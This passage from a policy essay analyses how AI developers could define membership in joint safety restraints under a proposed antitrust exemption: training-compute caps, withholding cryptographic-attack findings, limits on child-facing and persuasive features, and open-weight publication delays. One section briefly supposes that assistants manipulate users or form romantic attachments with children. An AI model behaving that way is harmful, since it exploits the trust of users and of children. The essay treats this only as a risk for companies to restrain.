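The bill doesn't define a frontier developer. Any "2 or more non-Federal entities" can use the exemption, so two companies could pause together, and a small start-up could join them. The bill sets a test of purpose instead of a membership threshold. Companies must show that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their action served another purpose. They have to prove this in court if someone sues, so the exemption is a defence, not immunity from lawsuits.

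The limits on abuse are less clear than the sponsors suggest. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's one-page summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), states that price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation stay illegal, but the clause in the bill that names these practices applies only to sharing information and assistance. For agreements to delay, the main protections are the purpose test and the government's power to seek an injunction. A court would probably reject price-fixing disguised as a safety delay, but might find it harder to judge an agreement about which company may release which model first.

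The Department of Justice could also stop a genuine safety agreement by showing that it was likely to increase the listed risks overall. A court might then have to examine how the members were chosen. If five American companies paused while Moonshot caught up, the department might argue that the pause made a dangerous Chinese model more likely. The companies would have to show that their group was large enough, or their pause short enough, to prevent that. Inviting Moonshot would be awkward because the bill treats some Chinese development of AI as a risk in itself.

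Notices to the department would be secret. This protects sensitive details, but outsiders might not know which companies had agreed to what unless the members published it themselves.

### Guidance instead of an exemption

The political climate was hostile to the proposal. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits. The Trump administration dismissed their request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) also called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

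Their suspicion is reasonable, since a pause among today's leading companies could protect those companies from competition whatever their motives. But a company can sincerely fear a technology and also profit from slowing its rivals, which is a good reason to examine an agreement's terms instead of guessing its members' motives.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous opinions from a group of antitrust specialists in November. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that existing law is adequate but guidance from the enforcement agencies would help. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that the engineers' case may prevent agencies from weighing safety against competition at all, which would limit what guidance could achieve.

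The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines on 23 February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be an AI giant without unlawful collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). As of August, the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security.

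The closest precedent suggests that guidance might not be enough. In April 2014, the agencies announced that antitrust law should not obstruct the sharing of information about cyberattacks. Companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. Private plaintiffs brought the September lawsuit, and Just Security notes that a statement by federal agencies can't stop such suits or claims under state law.

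Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement. The process often takes months, so it would suit a standing agreement on testing better than an urgent pause, when outsiders such as Moonshot could catch up while the developers waited for an answer.

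## Choosing a definition to fit the restraint

The table below applies five definitions to the same companies on 5 November 2026, when Moonshot had just published the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The chip estimates, however, are for the end of 2025, and the user numbers are for early 2026. A question mark means the evidence is close or speculative, and a dash means the company is not known to qualify.

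| Company | Training run of 10^25 FLOP | 500,000 H100-equivalents | Score of 40 on the Artificial Analysis index, version 5 | 100 million monthly users | Published model scoring 32 on the same index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| SpaceXAI | Yes | Yes | ? | – | – |
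| Moonshot | ? | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| ByteDance | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Alibaba | ? | – | – | Yes | – |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Tencent | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Baidu | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Mistral | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Nvidia | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Aramco, Huawei, Inflection | Yes (all three) | – | – | – | – |
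| **Total** | **12 to 14** | **5** | **5 or 6** | **9** | **3** |

When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its index on 27 October, Anthropic scored 58, OpenAI 57, Google 50 and Moonshot 46. Meta's place is based on its results by profession, which were within ten points of the leader's in all six fields. SpaceXAI was that close in only two. Alibaba has a question mark for compute because Epoch AI puts its Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP but calls the estimate speculative.

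No company meets all five tests. OpenAI, Google and Meta meet the first four but fail the last because they keep their best models private. Under a stricter capability test with a five-point margin, Google would have failed on 27 October and passed the next day, when its new model took first place. Meta would fail the user test if it instead required a 10 percent share of revenue.

Anthropic has the chips and the models but only about 65 million users. Moonshot qualifies because of one family of models, but it isn't known to have a large stock of chips or a large audience. DeepSeek has 140 million users and a strong published model, but its largest publicly estimated training run used less than half the compute of the European threshold.

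The right group for a restraint depends on how many companies must join it, how soon an outsider could undo it, and whether the members could see a breach.

### A cap on training runs

Suppose developers agree that none of them will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Only a company with enough chips can break the cap, so the chip definition fits best. It gives five members (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI), who need to value the next period at at least 0.80 times the present one. The 10^25 test would add Aramco and Inflection, and the user test would leave out Anthropic and SpaceXAI.

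The most worrying outsider is probably Moonshot. If it has the 20,000 H200 chips that Bloomberg reported, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in about seven months by using them all for one run. A six-month cap among the five therefore looks safer than a one-year cap, which would need Moonshot as a member or a promise from its chip suppliers. Money is also an obstacle for Chinese developers. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for a large run out of their other businesses.

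Chips are also becoming more plentiful. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed AI chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. That is more computing power than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025, and 3 percent of it could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about nine weeks. Companies that were far below a cutoff of 500,000 H100-equivalents when the members signed will therefore soon reach it.

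The amount of computing power a company owns is not a reliable measure of how much it uses for AI development. Epoch AI notes that much of Google's computing power is unavailable to Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it elsewhere. Google could reassign some of those chips to a training run, so an auditor would have to look at the whole company.

A cap that counted only the initial phase of training would not have slowed the work that turned K3 into Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the newer model as K3 with further training after that phase. It is no larger than K3, yet on Arena, a site where users try out competing models, its net improvement rate on long tasks was 5.1 percent, up from 0.9 percent for K3, according to 凤凰网科技's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026).

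The five could probably maintain a cap for six months with audited records and the cloud companies' cooperation. The antitrust risk would be high because the agreement would limit development directly.

### Withholding a dangerous capability

Holding back a dangerous capability matters most for companies that already have it or soon will. The capability definition therefore fits, but a general index is too imprecise for this purpose. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). A company can restrict access alone, but the benefit lasts only until another company releases a model with the same abilities.

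AI research on breaking encryption comes closest to a real case of several developers holding back together. Encryption keeps bank transfers and private messages secret by relying on mathematical problems that are too hard for an attacker to solve in practice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other was a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use.

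By December the companies were more secretive. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the US government of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results.

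The New York Times had reported the request on 3 December. According to its account, as summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the National Security Agency (NSA) approached OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier and asked them to halt the research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The evidence for the request comes from press reports, which the NSA has since disputed, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

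The companies' own statement of 5 December is firmer evidence of what they were willing to do. OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

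The statement contains no promise to pause. It defends testing models' cryptographic abilities as best practice, because early discovery gives defenders time to act. It describes what each company has done without specifying either company's obligations to the other or what would happen if one changed its mind. This omission probably lowers the antitrust risk but leaves little to enforce.

None of the definitions in the table would have picked out the right companies. The capability test includes Meta and Moonshot, which VandeHei does not mention, and the models that found the weaknesses were unreleased, so no public score could have identified them. In effect, the group consisted of the companies that told the government what they had found. That worked for companies willing to come forward, but it would miss a laboratory that made the same discovery and kept quiet. Google had also reported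 progress but did not sign the joint statement.

### Goldwasser's objection

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objects to slowing such research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or "a handful of AI laboratories". It adds that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and that cryptography has become strong because people keep attacking it in the open. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though that interest doesn't obviously favour either side.

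The joint statement provides some evidence for this view. If two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, a third could well do the same. But Goldwasser favours careful disclosure over slowing discovery. The objection therefore applies much more to the pause the government reportedly wanted than to the withholding the companies announced.

An invented example shows why withholding a method can be worthwhile even if discoveries spread. Suppose five outside laboratories each have a 3 percent chance per month of finding a weakness on their own. The chance that at least one finds it within six months is 1 − 0.97^30, or 60 percent. If publishing the method raised each laboratory's monthly chance to 30 percent, the combined chance would reach 83 percent within one month. Others will probably find the weakness in either case, but withholding the method could give defenders several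 months instead of a few weeks.

The time is useful only if people replace the vulnerable systems. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which the weaknesses don't affect, in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after the statement. Open-weight models trail by six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index, so they could catch up at about the time the companies finish. The companies made their discoveries before December, so part of that lead has already gone.

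Open models may be further behind on advanced mathematics than on ordinary hacking. On hard physics research problems in version 5 of the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 72 percent, but Kimi outscored every other model on a test of work in a computer terminal. Foreign governments and private laboratories are harder to judge because they may publish nothing.

Joint withholding by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google looks feasible for some months. Three members need a weight of only 0.67, and each relies on the same encryption as everyone else, so the temptation to reveal an attack is small. A pause in the research looks much less feasible. Outsiders could continue, members would struggle to see what a rival's mathematicians were asking an unreleased model, and both signatories have publicly defended the work.

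### Limits on persuasive and child-facing features

If developers agree not to let assistants manipulate users or form romantic attachments with children, the user definition fits best, because each member protects its own users whatever outsiders do. According to Counterpoint Research, the nine companies with more than 100 million users have 94 percent of users worldwide, compared with 65 percent for Meta, OpenAI and Google. Going from three members to nine raises the required weight from 0.67 to 0.89.

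A regional agreement can avoid most of that drawback. Without ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Tencent, the companies in the count have about 3 billion users, and Meta, OpenAI and Google have 88 percent of them. If few children in Europe or North America use the Chinese assistants, an agreement among those three companies may be enough there. The calculation treats all the unnamed "others" as non-Chinese, so the true share could be slightly higher.

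The main outsiders would be SpaceXAI and small companies that specialise in companion chatbots, which don't need a frontier model to attract users. Arena runs blind comparisons in which people vote for the better of two answers. In mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points and Kimi K3 ranked 22nd with 1,488, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point gap means people prefer the leader only about 56 percent of the time. So someone who misses a feature could switch to a much lower-ranked assistant and barely notice the difference in quality.

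Still, this is probably the easiest of the four restraints to sustain. Members can test one another's products, a breach harms only some users before the other members can respond, and the company responsible can reverse it. Persuasion is harder to check than romance with children, because the members would first have to agree on how to distinguish helpful advice from manipulation. The number of users is a poor guide to the number of children, so an agreement about children should count underage accounts if the companies can estimate them.

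### A promise not to publish weights

The published-weights test identifies companies only after they have published, which is too late for an agreement not to publish models above a set level. On 27 October, the best models with published weights were from DeepSeek and Z.ai, both scoring 32. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 but was available only through Moonshot's own service. A week and a half later, Moonshot published its weights, which raised the highest score among published models by 14 points.

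One company's restraint would have been enough to keep published models at 32 for those few days, but a longer promise must cover every company that could soon have a strong model and might publish it. These companies' rankings change quickly. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) still placed Moonshot behind Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek, but a month later Moonshot was ahead of all three. A better rule would therefore cover companies that have published a strong model within the past year and are developing another.

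That rule covers at least Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, MiniMax and Xiaomi, which would need a weight of 0.83. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn their money by keeping model weights private, so they would give up little by signing too. Their signatures might reassure the Chinese companies but would not reduce the temptation to publish.

The length of the lead is again uncertain. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Moonshot took 93 days to match the level of a closed American model. If a potential publisher can match the leaders' abilities in about three months, the six companies would face the same decision several times a year.

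A lasting promise not to publish looks unlikely to hold, mainly because publication can't be undone. An agreed delay between selling access and publishing is more realistic. Moonshot waited about twelve days with K3.1 Pro. If the six extended the wait to three months, a member that published early would gain only a short lead.

### Requiring every test or accepting any

Each definition misses companies that another would include. If the definitions are combined, which companies are covered depends heavily on how many tests a company must meet. The counts below come from the table of 5 November.

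| Tests a company must meet | Companies | Companies if every question mark is a yes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 18 | 18 |
| At least 2 | 9 | 10 |
| At least 3 | 4 | 6 |
| At least 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All 5 | 0 | 0 |

Requiring a company to meet several tests makes the group easier to leave, because failing one is enough, while accepting any one test makes it easier to enter. Suppose each test has a 20 percent chance of missing a company that could undo the restraint, and the errors are independent. Requiring three tests would miss such a company 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.8^3), while accepting any of the three would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. If each test also has a 20 percent chance of admitting a harmless company, requiring all three would admit one less than 1 percent of the time, and accepting any would admit one 49 percent of the time. In practice the errors overlap, since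 a company with few chips is also likely to have small training runs.

Including firms that pass any one test therefore makes sense when a single outsider could ruin the restraint, as with the cap on training runs. Requiring firms to pass several tests makes more sense when an outsider does limited damage and every extra member complicates the agreement. The tests should still relate to the restraint. Letting firms qualify through either the chip test or the user test, for example, would bring in Baidu and Tencent without protecting the cap any better.

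Epoch AI counts companies as frontier developers if they have the most computing power or if their models are globally competitive despite fewer resources. Applying that rule to the chip and capability columns gives six companies: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Moonshot. Requiring companies to pass both tests gives four, or five with SpaceXAI. Accepting either test suits the cap better because it includes Moonshot, which was the outsider most likely to break the cap.

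Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act takes a third approach. It lists criteria that the European Commission considers when deciding whether a general-purpose model below the compute threshold poses systemic risk. The criteria are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computation used in training, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, reach among businesses, and the number of registered end users. Only business reach has a numerical threshold. The Act presumes a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

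The Commission can designate a model that doesn't meet every criterion, and meeting one doesn't automatically lead to designation. It could designate a Moonshot model for its size and benchmark results even if the model fell just short of 10^25 FLOP and had few European users. This flexibility helps the Commission handle unusual companies well. But the criteria have no weights, so two careful officials could reach different decisions about the same model.

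A regulator can accept that because it has legal authority and a court can review its actions. Rival companies have neither that authority nor that oversight. If they want similar flexibility, they could use one numerical test for automatic membership and let an independent panel admit other companies on published grounds. For the cap on training runs, the chip test could admit the five, and the panel could consider Moonshot.

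### Who should draw the line, and when it should move

Companies could choose a definition that excuses them, since every company in the table is left out by at least one. Anthropic could argue for counting users, DeepSeek for counting compute, and Moonshot for counting chips. OpenAI, Google and Meta could argue that only published weights matter. If each of the 18 companies voted for every definition that left it out, published weights would win with 15 votes.

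Agreeing on the restraint first limits this freedom, since a company that has just accepted a cap on training runs would look foolish proposing to define the market by number of users. The companies could also choose the rule now and apply it to figures from a later date, so that nobody knows exactly which companies it will cover. This works better for benchmark scores than for chips, because a company usually knows how many chips it has ordered.

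Someone other than the members should do the measuring, though that won't remove every problem. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index on 23 October, ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google and three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later, version 5 of the index put it at 46, twelve points behind Opus 5.5. Under a ten-point margin, Moonshot would have been a member on 23 October but not on 27 October.

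Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index with version 5 to track capability over time on one continuous scale. Such a scale would suit a membership rule better than an index whose tests change every few months.

Revisions should make it easier to add a company than to remove one. For example, a company could join within a month of crossing the line but leave only after a year below it. Under that rule, Moonshot would not have escaped through a change of tests. A yearly review would be the time to raise the chip cutoff. Epoch AI says Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. A company whose computing capacity grew that fast could go from 125,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents between two reviews.

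The AI Act separates these roles to some extent. The Commission can update both the threshold and the Annex XIII criteria, a scientific panel can alert it to a model it has overlooked, and a developer can ask for reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons. A private agreement could copy the panel and the reassessment process, but a company that disliked the outcome could still leave.

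Governments can act faster and can compel companies to stay, but they may not explain their choices. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, in something like "a secret regulatory regime". Secrecy may be necessary when the subject is a weakness in encryption, but it would be a serious defect in a cap on training runs, because a company that doesn't know who else is bound can't tell whether a rival's large run breaks the cap or whether the rival was never bound by it.
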